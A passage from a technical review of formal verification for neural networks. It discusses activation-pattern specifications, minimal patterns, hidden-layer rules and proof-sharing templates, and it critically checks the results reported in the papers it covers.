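The example also shows that their algorithm can return a pattern that doesn't meet their definition. The definition requires at least a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern, but the algorithm checks each neuron separately. At δ = 0.8, each requirement holds for at least 80 percent of the red points, but only 70 percent satisfy all of them. The difference could be much larger with hundreds of neurons. If each of 751 neurons had exceptions in a random 1 percent of images, only 0.05 percent of the images would follow the whole pattern. The actual pattern for the digit 0 has 751 neurons at δ = 0.99, and about 79 percent of the training images follow it, so the exceptions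 must be rarer than 1 percent for many neurons or fall mostly on the same unusual images. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is approximate.

Xu, a co-author of the paper, explains in the thesis *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining* (2024) that the threshold is needed because, in larger networks with more varied data, few neurons have the same state for every image of a class. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 experiments has 2,568 ReLUs, and Geng and colleagues report that no pattern exists for it at δ = 1.

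### Two statements for a verifier

Write Pᵢ for the pattern of class i. Geng and colleagues want a verifier to prove two statements about these patterns:

- NAP robustness: for every x, if x follows Pᵢ, then N(x) = i.
- Non-ambiguity: for every x and every pair of different classes i and j, if x follows Pᵢ, then x does not follow Pⱼ.

A neural activation pattern (NAP) is robust if it is sufficient for its class over the whole input space, with no reference image or radius. The region a NAP describes can be non-convex, because a class pattern need not be closed in the way input properties are.

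Non-ambiguity is obvious when one pattern requires a neuron to be on and another requires it to be off, because no input can follow both. The red and green patterns in the example conflict on neurons 4 and 5. If two patterns do not conflict, the verifier has to search for an input that follows both.

If two patterns are both sufficient for their classes, no input can follow both, because the network gives only one answer per input. The non-ambiguity check is therefore most informative when it fails, since at least one of the two patterns must then be insufficient. At δ = 1, Geng and colleagues could construct, for every pair of digits, inputs that follow both patterns, so at least nine of the ten patterns are insufficient. The verifier also found inputs that follow the pattern for the digit 1 but that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9.

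At δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved non-ambiguity for all 45 pairs of digits. They also proved that every input that follows the pattern for 1 is classified as a 1, but they report this stronger result only for that digit. Non-ambiguity does not imply it, because an input could follow only the pattern for 2 and still be classified as a 3.

Adding the pattern lets a verifier prove a statement about every possible image, even though it often fails on a small ball without the pattern. The pattern fixes the states of most neurons, so the verifier does not have to consider both cases for them. The network in this experiment has four layers of 256 neurons, and the pattern for 1 fixes 745 of the 1,024 neurons, leaving 279 for the verifier to deal with. For a ball of radius 0.2 around one image of a 1, the verifier found counterexamples from three classes and ran out of time on the other six.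 With the pattern added, it ruled out all nine classes even at radius 1, which includes every possible image.

### How many images follow their pattern

Geng and colleagues counted how many MNIST test images follow the pattern of their own digit and how many "intruders" from other digits also follow it. Added up over the ten digits, their counts are:

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Intruders |
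|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 of 10,000 (97.5%) | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 (78.2%) | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 (29.2%) | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 (7.8%) | 0 |

The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023 has the same counts as the 2022 preprint. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.99 reduces coverage by about 19 percentage points, but it removes almost nine tenths of the intruders and makes at least one pattern provable. Lowering it to 0.95 reduces coverage by another 49 points and removes only 23 more intruders.

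The 84 percent recall on MNIST stated in the paper's abstract is for the digit 1 alone, where 959 of 1,135 test images follow the pattern. Coverage for the other digits ranges from 71 percent for the 8s to 82 percent for the 9s. The digit 1 is also the only one with a reported proof of NAP robustness, so the proved region contains 959 of the 10,000 test images, just under 10 percent. This is still far better than balls of radius 0.2 around the training images, which contain no test images.

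Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern is, to some extent, a "reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST". However, it leaves out about one in six images of a 1. It also includes any meaningless image that puts the 745 neurons into the right states. The proof guarantees that the network will classify such an image as a 1, but not that a person would.

If a pattern is sufficient, the network assigns any intruder to the pattern's digit, so the error is in the network or the label rather than the pattern. The paper shows a test image labelled 7 that follows a "verified" pattern for 1, and argues that the label is wrong. However, the table lists no intruders for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 and eight at δ = 1, so the image probably follows the pattern for δ = 1, which is not sufficient.

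Xu examined such images for all ten digits and found some whose labels are hard to defend, such as a 5 that is hard to recognise and that the network classifies as 0. A person can still read others correctly, such as an 8 with a small upper loop and a 9 with a short tail, which the network also classifies as 0. Xu calls these decisions unsurprising, but they are still errors on images that follow the pattern for 0.

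### Reducing a pattern to what the proof needs

A mined pattern contains every neuron that passes the threshold, even if it is unnecessary for the proof, and each unnecessary requirement may exclude images. In a 2024 paper, published in 2025 at a conference on neuro-symbolic systems, Geng and colleagues therefore looked for minimal patterns. A sufficient pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons would make it insufficient.

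In the four-neuron network, the class 1 pattern at δ = 1 is "a on, c on, d off", because the three class 1 inputs from the earlier example share these states, while b varies.

1. Free a. The condition "c on, d off" is still sufficient, so a stays free.
2. Free c. The condition "d off" also admits (−1, 0), where the outputs tie, so c has to be fixed again.
3. Free d. The condition "c on" is sufficient, because c and d are never on together.

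The minimal pattern is "c on", which covers all of class 1. But c is on exactly when the answer is class 1, so the pattern is just a restatement of the answer. This can also happen in larger networks, because class patterns may include neurons from the last hidden layer. The published tables give only the total number of neurons in each pattern, so they don't show whether the minimal patterns consist mostly of neurons from the last layers.

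The example uses Coarsen, which is the deletion algorithm with neurons in place of input features. It needs one verifier call for each neuron in the pattern. Geng and colleagues also propose two faster methods.

StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons and keeps the shorter pattern if the verifier can prove it. If a minimal pattern has s neurons and each neuron stays fixed with probability θ, all s stay fixed with probability θˢ. The target is θ = e^(−1/s), which gives a success rate of 1/e, or about 37 percent. A higher θ would succeed more often but free fewer neurons each time. Since s is unknown in advance, StochCoarsen adjusts θ as it runs.

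OptAdvPrune attacks the training images and compares each adversarial example with the pattern. Suppose the pattern requires neurons 1, 2 and 4 to be on, but only neuron 1 is on in an adversarial example. If the pattern left both 2 and 4 free, it would include this example, so at least one of them must stay in the pattern, and OptAdvPrune keeps both. It combines the neurons it keeps from all the attacks and calls the verifier only at the end.

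The main experiment used the same MNIST network as before, with δ = 0.99. Each cell gives the number of neurons in the pattern, the number of verifier calls and the share of the digit's test images that follow the pattern.

| Method | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 751; 1; 71.51% | 745; 1; 70.11% | 712; 1; 75.24% |
| Coarsen | 480; 751; 98.78% | 491; 745; 98.59% | 506; 712; 97.45% |
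| StochCoarsen | 532; 33; 93.01% | 559; 27; 93.68% | 562; 25; 93.64% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618; 15; 81.32% | 630; 18; 85.51% | 699; 21; 84.12% |

Coarsen's pattern for 0 covers 968 of the 980 test images, one more than the mined pattern at δ = 1, and it comes with a proof, which most of the patterns at δ = 1 lack. Removing the unnecessary neurons restores nearly all the coverage lost by lowering δ to 0.99.

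The size of the improvement is less certain, because the two papers report different coverage for the mined patterns. With the same network and δ, the earlier table has 775 of 980 zeros following their pattern, or 79.1 percent, compared with 71.51 in the new paper. The earlier figure is 84.5 percent rather than 70.11 for the digit 1, and 78.0 rather than 75.24 for the digit 4. Geng and colleagues describe the sizes of the mined patterns as consistent with their earlier work and do not mention the difference in coverage. Unlike the figures for Coarsen, the new figures for the mined patterns do not correspond to whole numbers of test images, so they may be averages or come from different data. Measured against the earlier table, Coarsen's gain for the digit 0 is about 20 percentage points rather than 27.

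The appendix gives results for the other seven digits, but most of its rows repeat those for 0, 1 and 4 under other labels. For example, the rows for 2 and 7 give the same pattern sizes and call counts as those for 0. Therefore, only the three digits in the main table have usable results.

It is also unclear from the description of the MNIST experiment what the verifier proved about these patterns. In the 2024 paper, a pattern counts as a specification if it guarantees the class either everywhere or only within a ball around a reference image. If the proofs hold only within balls, the coverage figures would include many images to which no proof applies.

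Two other experiments suggest that the improvement is not limited to digits. One used a breast-tumour classifier with four layers of 32 neurons. At δ = 0.95, Coarsen cut the two class patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32. Test coverage rose from 81.40 to 95.35 percent for one class and from 80.28 to 94.37 percent for the other. These percentages imply a test set of only 114 cases, of which the mined patterns covered 92 and the minimal patterns covered 108.

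The other experiment used the aircraft collision-avoidance network and the same slice of inputs in which patterns from three reference points and their neighbourhoods had covered 7.64 percent of the "weak left" area. A common pattern for the three points alone covered 10.61 percent, and a pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.36 percent. Coarsening raised this to 32.43 percent, but about two thirds of the area the pattern was learned from remained uncovered.

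### Why "minimal" depends on the time limit

Geng and colleagues gave the verifier five minutes per call and kept the neuron in the pattern if it ran out of time. Some of the 480 neurons in the pattern for 0 may therefore be there only because five minutes was too short, but the paper does not report how many. In the pixel explanations of De Palma and colleagues, every pixel in the standard explanations was kept because the verifier timed out.

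A longer limit would require much more computing time, since 751 calls of five minutes each already take up to 63 hours. A faster verifier or a different order of neurons could also produce a different "minimal" pattern from the same network.

Geng and colleagues want to use minimal patterns to identify the neurons responsible for robust predictions. They call a neuron essential if it belongs to at least one minimal pattern. Their figures suggest that few of the 480 neurons are irreplaceable. If those 480 were the only minimal pattern, random sampling would free about one neuron in every five calls even with the best choice of θ, or about seven in 33 calls, but StochCoarsen freed 219 in 33 calls. Either many different patterns are sufficient, or Coarsen kept many neurons only because the verifier ran out of time. In both cases, belonging to the pattern is weak evidence that a neuron is important.

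Geng and colleagues also write that StochCoarsen maintains minimality, but 33 verifier calls cannot establish this. To show that a neuron is necessary, the verifier must find an input from another class that meets every requirement except the one on that neuron. Each of the 532 neurons needs its own counterexample, and 33 calls can return at most 33 counterexamples.

OptAdvPrune, by contrast, may miss essential neurons. Geng and colleagues describe the neurons it finds as an upper bound, meaning that they should include all essential ones, but for the digit 0, its 618 neurons include only 445 of the 480 in Coarsen's pattern. Unless the other 35 were timeouts, the attacks missed them, which is to be expected because attacks find only some of the adversarial examples that exist. The result can still be a useful starting point, and the verifier confirmed the patterns in the table with 15 to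 21 calls per digit.

### How the volume estimate works

Geng and colleagues also estimated how much the regions grow. Computing a region's exact volume is at least NP-hard, so they use the volume of a box as an estimate. They start from a training image that follows the pattern and lies as centrally as possible among the others that do. They then raise and lower one pixel at a time until the input no longer follows the pattern. These limits set the sides of the box.

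For the digit 0, the box for Coarsen's pattern has about 10^8 times the volume of the box for the mined pattern. For the digits 1 and 4, the factors are 10^6 and 10^9. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a factor of 10^8 requires each pixel's range to grow by only 2.4 percent on average. The tumour network has just 30 inputs, so its factor of 10^5 corresponds to ranges about 47 percent wider.

The estimate can also be far from the true volume because the method never tests the corners of the box, where many pixels change at once. Suppose a region contains all images whose pixel changes from a central image add up to at most r. Each pixel alone can change by r in either direction, so the box has sides of length 2r. But changing two pixels by r each gives an image outside the region. With 784 pixels, the box would have about 10^1930 times the volume of the region, a far larger factor than those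 in the paper. Comparing two boxes may cancel some of this error, but only if the two regions have similar shapes.

The choice of central image makes the estimate more uncertain, and Geng and colleagues warn that an image in a corner of the region would strongly bias it. The increase in test coverage is better evidence that minimal patterns are broader, because it is measured on actual digits.

### What a class pattern says about the class

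Even after pruning, the pattern for 0 lists 480 neurons and the state each must be in. No one can read this as a description of a zero, and Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work. They expect minimal patterns, being shorter, to be easier to interpret than mined ones. They are probably right, but the pattern for 0 still has about nine times as many conditions as the rule for "circle" that Formica and colleagues mined from a single layer, and that rule was already hard to call readable.

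Most of the conditions are not specific to the digit either. At δ = 0.99, between 78 and 83 percent of the neurons in the pattern for 1 also appear in the pattern for each other digit. (The count seems to include only neurons with the same required state in both patterns, because at δ = 0.5 every neuron enters every pattern and the overlap is still below 100 percent.) Many of the shared neurons may be off for almost any handwritten digit, and so reflect what MNIST images have in common more than anything about the digit 1. They can still be necessary for a proof, because the verifier has to exclude images that look like no digit at all.

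Xu used a program to blacken as many pixels as possible in an image while a small MNIST network still gave the right answer. Often only a few dots remained, such as one in the middle for a 1, and the network's confidence was barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing. When Xu also required every neuron to keep the state it had for the original image, the digits remained easy to recognise, with little more than small holes in the thicker strokes. Xu concludes that activation patterns preserve the important information in an image.

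This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second version is a much stricter condition, and we would expect more pixels to survive whether or not the neurons represent anything meaningful. It also uses the full signature of one image rather than a pattern shared by a class. A class pattern leaves many neurons unconstrained, so images that satisfy it need not look alike.

As with mined rules, a proof cannot show that the network is right, because the property being proved comes from the network. If someone trained a network on images with the labels 1 and 7 swapped, a verifier could prove that every input with the activation pattern shared by sevens is classified as a 1.

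*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this circularity by taking specifications from existing reference algorithms for the same task. It argues that, unlike mined activation patterns, these specifications apply beyond one network and can be checked by experts against what they know about the task. This is an advantage where a reference algorithm exists, as it does for some tasks in computer systems. Handwriting recognition has no comparable algorithm, which is why Geng and colleagues derived their specifications from the network.

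### Unproved patterns in VGG-19

Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They used only its fully connected layers, which have 8,192 neurons, and five classes, including Labrador retrievers and acorn squash. They acknowledge that verifying a pattern on a network this large is currently impossible, so none of these patterns has been verified.

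The five mined patterns have between 691 and 1,978 neurons and cover 29 to 40 percent of the test images of their class. OptAdvPrune shortened all five, but coverage fell from 29.23 to 25.68 percent for acorn squash and from 33.84 to 23.07 percent for confectionery. Freeing neurons in a pattern cannot lower its coverage, so either the method did more than free neurons or the figures come from different images. A third method, which uses gradients, found patterns of 256 to 611 neurons that cover 44 to 87 percent.

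Geng and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence instead of a proof. The first uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a class score. When they removed every neuron outside the pattern from the calculation, the highlighted areas hardly changed. When they used another class's pattern, the highlighted areas were different. This suggests that the patterns retain neurons that matter for the score. However, a neuron that is off has no influence on the highlighting, so removing thousands of neurons may have changed much less than it seems. Even identical highlighting would not show that the pattern is sufficient for the answer.

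The second kind of evidence comes from adversarial attacks. Geng and colleagues chose correctly classified images that follow their class pattern. For each image, they generated 100 adversarial examples with each of two attack methods. None of these examples followed the pattern, so they argue that the patterns could already be used as a defence.

That conclusion needs a harder test. The attacks tried only to change the network's answer, without trying to preserve the pattern. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to do both, and an input that succeeded would be the kind of counterexample a verifier looks for. The patterns are also very strict, covering on average only about 40 percent of their class's training images. A defence that rejected every input outside its class pattern would therefore also reject most ordinary photographs of these objects.

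### Later work on class patterns

Nobody outside the original group seems to have repeated the proofs of class patterns. Later work has instead used the idea to produce shorter rules whose agreement with the network can be measured.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, choose one layer and look for neurons that distinguish a class from the others. For each neuron and class, they find the threshold t that maximises a score they call purity:

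purity(t) = share of the class with activation at or above t + share of all other inputs with activation below t

A neuron scores 2 if it separates the class perfectly and about 1 if it responds the same way to every class. The method therefore leaves out neurons of the second kind, which make up much of an MNIST class pattern. The thresholds also address a limitation Geng and colleagues noted in 2024, that a simple "on" treats all positive values alike.

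The method keeps the highest-scoring neurons for each class and records which of them are above their thresholds for each training input. A decision tree then condenses these records into a short rule. On four small benchmarks, the rule sets averaged between 4 and 11 clauses, with about 3 to 7 conditions per clause. A person can read rules of this length, but still has to work out what each neuron's condition means in terms of the input.

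Geng and colleagues found that the rules gave the same answer as the network 90.3 to 92.7 percent of the time. A competing method, CGXPLAIN, agreed slightly more often on three of the four benchmarks but took about 3 to 120 times as long. At 92 percent agreement, the rules disagree with the network on about one input in twelve, so they describe its usual behaviour but do not guarantee its output for any particular input. Class patterns were originally meant to provide that guarantee.

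Because the method no longer depends on a verifier, it can be applied to other kinds of network. Geng and colleagues used it to explain how DistilBERT, a language model with six layers, sorts about 5,000 Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. *LogicXGNN* (2025) applies a similar method to networks that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. It records which hidden conditions each correctly classified training example meets, then uses a decision tree to turn these records into rules for each class.

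## Proofs that join an input region to a hidden-layer condition

Anyone who needs a guarantee for particular inputs, such as a range of flight situations, has to describe them by their input values, because nobody knows in advance which neurons they will activate. A hidden-layer condition can still help by splitting a hard proof into two easier ones, excluding troublesome inputs from the region, or letting a verifier reuse one proof for many regions.

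### A stepping stone inside the network

To prove that every input in a region A gives an output that satisfies B, Gopinath and colleagues look for a condition σ on one hidden layer and prove two statements:

1. Every input in A satisfies σ.
2. Every input that satisfies σ gives an output that satisfies B.

The proof that A forces σ needs only the layers up to the one that σ constrains. The proof that σ forces B does not depend on A, so it can be reused for other input regions with the same output condition. Researchers who verify ordinary software also use such intermediate conditions, which they call interpolants.

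One input region for the four-neuron network is the square where x1 lies between 1 and 2 and x2 between −3 and −2. There x1 − x2 is at least 3 and x1 + x2 is at most 0, so neuron a is on and b is off throughout. We already know that this pattern guarantees class 1, which completes the proof. The same pattern can't prove class 1 for the ball of radius 0.5 around (1, −1), because b is on in half of that ball. The network still outputs class 1 everywhere in the ball, and "c on" would work as the intermediate condition. If a region does not force one condition, the statement about the output may still be true, and another condition may prove it.

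Gopinath and colleagues tried the method on three regions of the ACAS Xu input space where the advice should always be "clear of conflict". For each region they picked the mined rule that covered the most training inputs, which was always the broad layer-5 rule for that advice.

| Flight situations | Training inputs that satisfy the rule | Direct proof | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, both aircraft fast | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
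| Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, almost any speeds | 5,276 of 7,618 | unfinished after 12 hours | longest parallel job 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Intruder over 55,947 feet away and very slow, drone fast | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | longest parallel job 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the seven-minute proof is a true two-step proof. The verifier took five minutes to show that the network gives the advice whenever the rule holds, and two minutes to show that the rule holds throughout the region. The proof used the strengthened rule, which fixes the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. That rule allows at most four of the 2^50 conceivable combinations of states, so it retains little of the original rule's generality. The proof still worked because every situation in the region puts those 48 neurons into the same states.

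In the other two regions, about a third or more of the training inputs did not satisfy the rule, so being in the region could not guarantee it. Gopinath and colleagues therefore used the rule to split the proof into smaller checks. As in their proofs of the 3,600 input properties, they broke the rule down into convex regions and checked the advice in each one directly. These checks ran in parallel and took an hour for the second region in the table and six minutes for the third. They then fitted boxes inside the convex regions, divided the part of the input region outside the boxes into pieces, and checked those in parallel too.

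This produced a proof, whereas the direct attempt had run for 12 hours without finding one. But the times are hard to compare, because the table compares the longest of many parallel jobs with a single run, and Gopinath and colleagues do not report the total computing time. Any sensible way of dividing the region might also have shortened the longest job, so these two cases are weak evidence that hidden-layer rules are useful. The seven-minute proof is better evidence, but it is only one example.

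### Balls restricted to a class pattern

No verifier can prove a ball robust if it contains an adversarial example. Geng and colleagues therefore also tried a smaller region, made up of the inputs in the ball that follow the class activation pattern (NAP). If the network assigns x₀ to class i, the verifier has to prove that

for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and x follows Pᵢ, then N(x) = i.

The pattern again makes the proof easier. The ball also helps by narrowing the region when the pattern alone does not guarantee the class, as Geng and colleagues explained in 2024.

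They tested this on the seven MNIST problems from the 2021 competition that had known counterexamples. With patterns mined at δ = 1, which nearly all images of a class follow, the verifier could rule out every wrong class for only one of the seven images at radius 0.05. With the stricter patterns at δ = 0.99, it succeeded for all seven, and for six of them even at radius 0.3.

Two of those six are images of a 1. The verifier had already proved that the pattern for 1 guarantees the answer for every possible input, so the ball adds nothing in those two cases. In the one failure, around an image of a 9, the verifier ruled out three classes, ran out of time on five, and found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4. The pattern for 9 therefore does not guarantee the answer by itself, even though no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at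 this δ.

The CIFAR-10 experiment also used seven images with known counterexamples. The table shows how many of them the verifier could prove.

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.024 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.12 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The count in the middle cell is too low and should be four. For two images, the verifier timed out at radius 0.024 but succeeded at 0.12 with the same pattern. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the proof at 0.12 also covers 0.024.

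"Proved" also means less here than on MNIST, because Geng and colleagues followed the competition's rules and checked only one wrong class per image, the next one in the data set's numbering. The three successes at radius 0.12 rule out "truck" for certain inputs near an image of a ship, "horse" for certain inputs near a frog, and "ship" for certain inputs near a horse, but none of them rules out the other eight wrong classes.

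These proofs do not establish robustness in the ordinary sense, because they exclude by assumption adversarial examples that are still in the original balls and that the network still misclassifies. In the four-neuron network, for example, the ball of radius 1.1 around (1, −1) contains (0, 0.1), which belongs to class 2. The class pattern "a on, c on, d off" excludes that point. With this restriction a verifier could prove a ball of any radius, but an attacker has no reason to choose only inputs that keep neuron a on.

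Geng and colleagues describe the restriction as a way to focus on valid test inputs instead of adversarial examples. That would be a good defence if valid inputs reliably followed the pattern, but many MNIST test images do not follow their pattern at δ = 0.99, and most do not at δ = 0.90. The paper reports no such figures for CIFAR-10, where the proofs at radius 0.12 needed δ = 0.95 or 0.90.

The formula does not require the reference image to follow the pattern. If the image does not follow it, the restricted ball leaves out its own centre. If nothing in the ball follows the pattern, the statement is true only because there is nothing to check. The published results do not show whether the reference images follow their patterns. This would be easy to test, and confirming it would make the larger radii more convincing.

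The guarantee could be useful in a system that checks whether each input matches the pattern and gives no answer if it does not. Within the ball, such a system would never return a wrong class that the verifier had ruled out, but it would also give no answer for some ordinary images.

### Templates at a hidden layer

Bound propagation recomputes every neuron's range for each new region. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) observes that this repeats a lot of work. If a region's ranges at some layer lie inside ranges that the verifier has already proved safe, the remaining layers need no further calculation. The paper calls the stored set of ranges a template. A template is a layer property with numerical thresholds, like many of Prophecy's rules, and the proof covers every combination of values within its ranges.

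In the four-neuron network, a template at the first layer could allow any a from 1 to 10 and any b from 0 to 2. Neuron c then receives at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and d receives a negative number, so the network outputs class 1. The ball of radius 0.5 around (1, −1) gives a from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 1, and the ball of the same radius around (5, −4) gives a from 8 to 10 and b from 0 to 2. Both sets of ranges fit the template, so one proof about the second layer is enough for both balls, even though they are far apart.

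Fischer and colleagues build a template by searching for the largest ball around an image that the verifier can prove. They take the neurons' ranges at the chosen layer, which form a box, and scale the box to the largest size that the verifier can still prove. If a region does not fit inside the template, the verifier passes it through the remaining layers as usual, so the method never proves less than the original verifier.

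Their main test lets an attacker change every pixel in a 2 by 2 patch to any value. An MNIST image has 729 possible patch positions, and each requires its own proof. No patch region lies inside a ball of radius 0.1 or 0.2 in input space, because a pixel can change from black to white. But inside the network, most patch regions fit within the ranges that such a ball produces. The test network had five layers of 100 neurons and was specially trained for robustness.

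| Radius of the ball | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

On larger networks, templates made patch proofs 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Proofs for small rotations combined with contrast and brightness changes became 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast. All of these speed-ups come from proving many changes to the same image.

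The gain is limited because every region still has to pass through the layers before the template. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, express this in a formula. For a network with L layers of equal cost and a template at layer k that matches a share ρ of the regions,

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where c is the cost of building and checking templates as a share of the ordinary proof time. In one of Fischer and colleagues' MNIST networks, a template at layer 2 of 7 matched 85.6 percent of the patches. Without any overhead, this would make the proofs about 2.6 times as fast. The measured speed-up was 1.83, which implies an overhead of about 16 percent. A deeper template usually matches more regions but saves fewer layers.

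Templates waste time if few regions match them. For each network, Das and colleagues tested 750,000 regions derived from ten images. In each region, an attacker may change a few pixels completely. They compared a fixed strategy from earlier work, with one template at each of layers 2 and 3, with their own program, FastCert, which first tries templates on 200 sample regions per image and then uses only the templates likely to save time. The table gives five of their results for one type of bound propagation.

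| Network and training | Matched, fixed | Matched, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for provable patch robustness | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, trained on PGD attacks | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD attacks | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

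A speed-up below 1 means the templates slowed the verifier down. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy across all tests.

Das and colleagues explain the differences mostly by unstable neurons, whose range in a region includes both positive and negative values. A template has to contain the ranges of every region it matches, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those regions is also unstable in the template. If each region makes different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has too many unstable neurons for the verifier to prove it. To measure this, they count the neurons in a layer that stay stable in at least a given share of the regions. A high count usually went with many matches, but not in the early layers of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table. There, most neurons stayed on or stayed off across regions, but hardly any region fitted the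 template. This can happen because a neuron that is on in two regions may still take very different values in each.

### Proofs shared between images

Fischer and colleagues conjecture two reasons why matches become more common in deeper layers. One is that bound propagation becomes less precise with every layer, and looser ranges are more likely to contain other ranges. The other is that a network gradually discards pixel details, so the activations of similar inputs move closer together. Only the second reason concerns the network rather than the verifier. The patch experiment cannot distinguish between them, because both would make matches more common with depth, and all the regions for a given template come from one image.

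An experiment in their appendix is more useful here because it shares proofs between different images. They built templates from MNIST training images, up to 25 for each digit and layer, and tested whether the balls around new test images would fit into them. At radius 0.05, the results were:

| Template layer | One template per digit | Up to 25 templates per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 7.5% of test balls | 28.4% |
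| Layer 4 | 19.5% | 57.6% |

On average, one box at layer 4 thus contains the ranges for about 200 test images of its digit. In the input space, no ball of this radius contains a second image of its digit. This is evidence that different images come together inside this network. Every template also has a proof, which most mined rules lack. Enlarging the templates at both layers and adding linear conditions to exclude counterexamples raised the share to 65.2 percent.

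The practical gain was small. The fastest version reduced the time for the whole test set from about 292 to 241 seconds, a speed-up of 1.21. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that building the templates takes several hours. At a saving of 51 seconds per 10,000 images, it takes about 700,000 images to make up for one hour of preparation.

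The network had also been trained to keep its provable ranges narrow, which makes matches more likely. Das and colleagues' results show how much training matters even for changes to a single image. They found no matches on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but the verifier could prove only 54 percent of the regions for that network, so its bounds may have been too loose to find useful templates. The lack of matches therefore does not prove that the network's activations stay far apart.

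Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's own program, BaVerLy, needs no prepared templates. It proves the balls around a given set of images in small groups:

1. Run all images of a class through the network and compare their activation signatures. Group images whose signatures differ in few neurons.
2. Compute each ball's ranges separately up to a chosen layer.
3. From that layer on, check all balls in the group together. If the verifier finds no counterexample, every ball in the group is robust.
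4. If it finds one, identify the ball whose ranges contain it, check that ball separately from the input onwards, and continue with the rest of the group.

BaVerLy adjusts the group size as it runs, up to a maximum of four or eight balls in the main experiments. On 20 sets of 100 images each, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one. In the best case, the time fell from 24 hours to 6. The comparison was with MIPVerify, the exact 2019 verifier that BaVerLy builds on, so it doesn't show that grouping would be faster than a newer verifier such as α,β-CROWN. Some supporting tests also used tiny balls. For example, learning the group size made BaVerLy 2.5 times as fast as choosing it at random, in a test with a radius of 0.00001, about a 400th of one brightness step.

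Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also expect images of one class to become more alike in deeper layers. They tried joining the balls at the input instead, in a single box around the group. After ten hours, this version had proved at most two balls, while BaVerLy settled all 98 in under an hour and a half. But the input version also lacked BaVerLy's method for keeping the balls separate within a group and for removing a suspicious one, so the choice of layer may explain only part of the difference.

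A successful group is weaker evidence of convergence than a matched template, because all regions that match a template lie inside one box at the hidden layer. BaVerLy checks a union of separate boxes, which can pass together even if they are far apart. The best layer for joining the balls was not especially deep. In six tests on fully connected networks, it was layer 1 three times, layer 2 once and layer 3 twice. Joining later would have required more separate work for each ball, so these results measure a trade-off between time and precision rather than the depth at which images become similar.

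The grouping depends surprisingly little on the network's hidden neurons. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen grouped CIFAR-10 images by standard measures of visual similarity instead of activation signatures, BaVerLy took only about 13 percent longer on average. The difference between signatures was also a poor predictor of proof time. For images of the digit 1, groups whose signatures differed in up to 70 neurons took from one to nine minutes, whereas groups of eight images consistently took four to six minutes.

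## Whether deeper layers hold broader meaning

Many researchers expect a network's deeper layers to represent more abstract properties of the input than its early layers do. Gopinath and colleagues used hidden layers to find conditions that group inputs "semantically similar in the eye of the network", and the MNIST rules they mined grouped different ways of writing a digit. This expectation combines a claim about breadth, that deeper layers treat more inputs alike, with a claim about meaning, that those inputs share something a person could name. Part of the claim about breadth follows from how layered networks compute, but the claim about meaning has to be tested, and experiments have given conflicting results.

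### Groups of inputs can merge but not split

Write hₖ(x) for the outputs of layer k on input x, and f for the function that computes layer k + 1 from layer k. If hₖ(x) = hₖ(x′), then

hₖ₊₁(x) = f(hₖ(x)) = f(hₖ(x′)) = hₖ₊₁(x′).

If two inputs produce identical values at one layer, they also produce identical values at every later layer, including the output. Groups of inputs that share the same values at a layer can therefore merge at deeper layers, but they cannot split.

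In the four-neuron network, the input (1, −1) gives a = 2 and b = 0, as does every other input on the half-line that starts there and runs down through (0, −2). At the second layer, all these inputs give c = 1 and d = 0. So does (4.5, 0.5), although its first-layer values are a = 4 and b = 5. The group of inputs that share these second-layer values is larger than the first group, and forms a bent line that extends without end in both directions. The group that shares the same final answer is larger still and includes all of class 1.

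The argument assumes that hₖ contains everything the later layers receive, so matching the values on one branch is not enough in a network with skip connections. For this reason, when Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for different stimuli that produce the same activations in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they matched activations only at points where all branches join.

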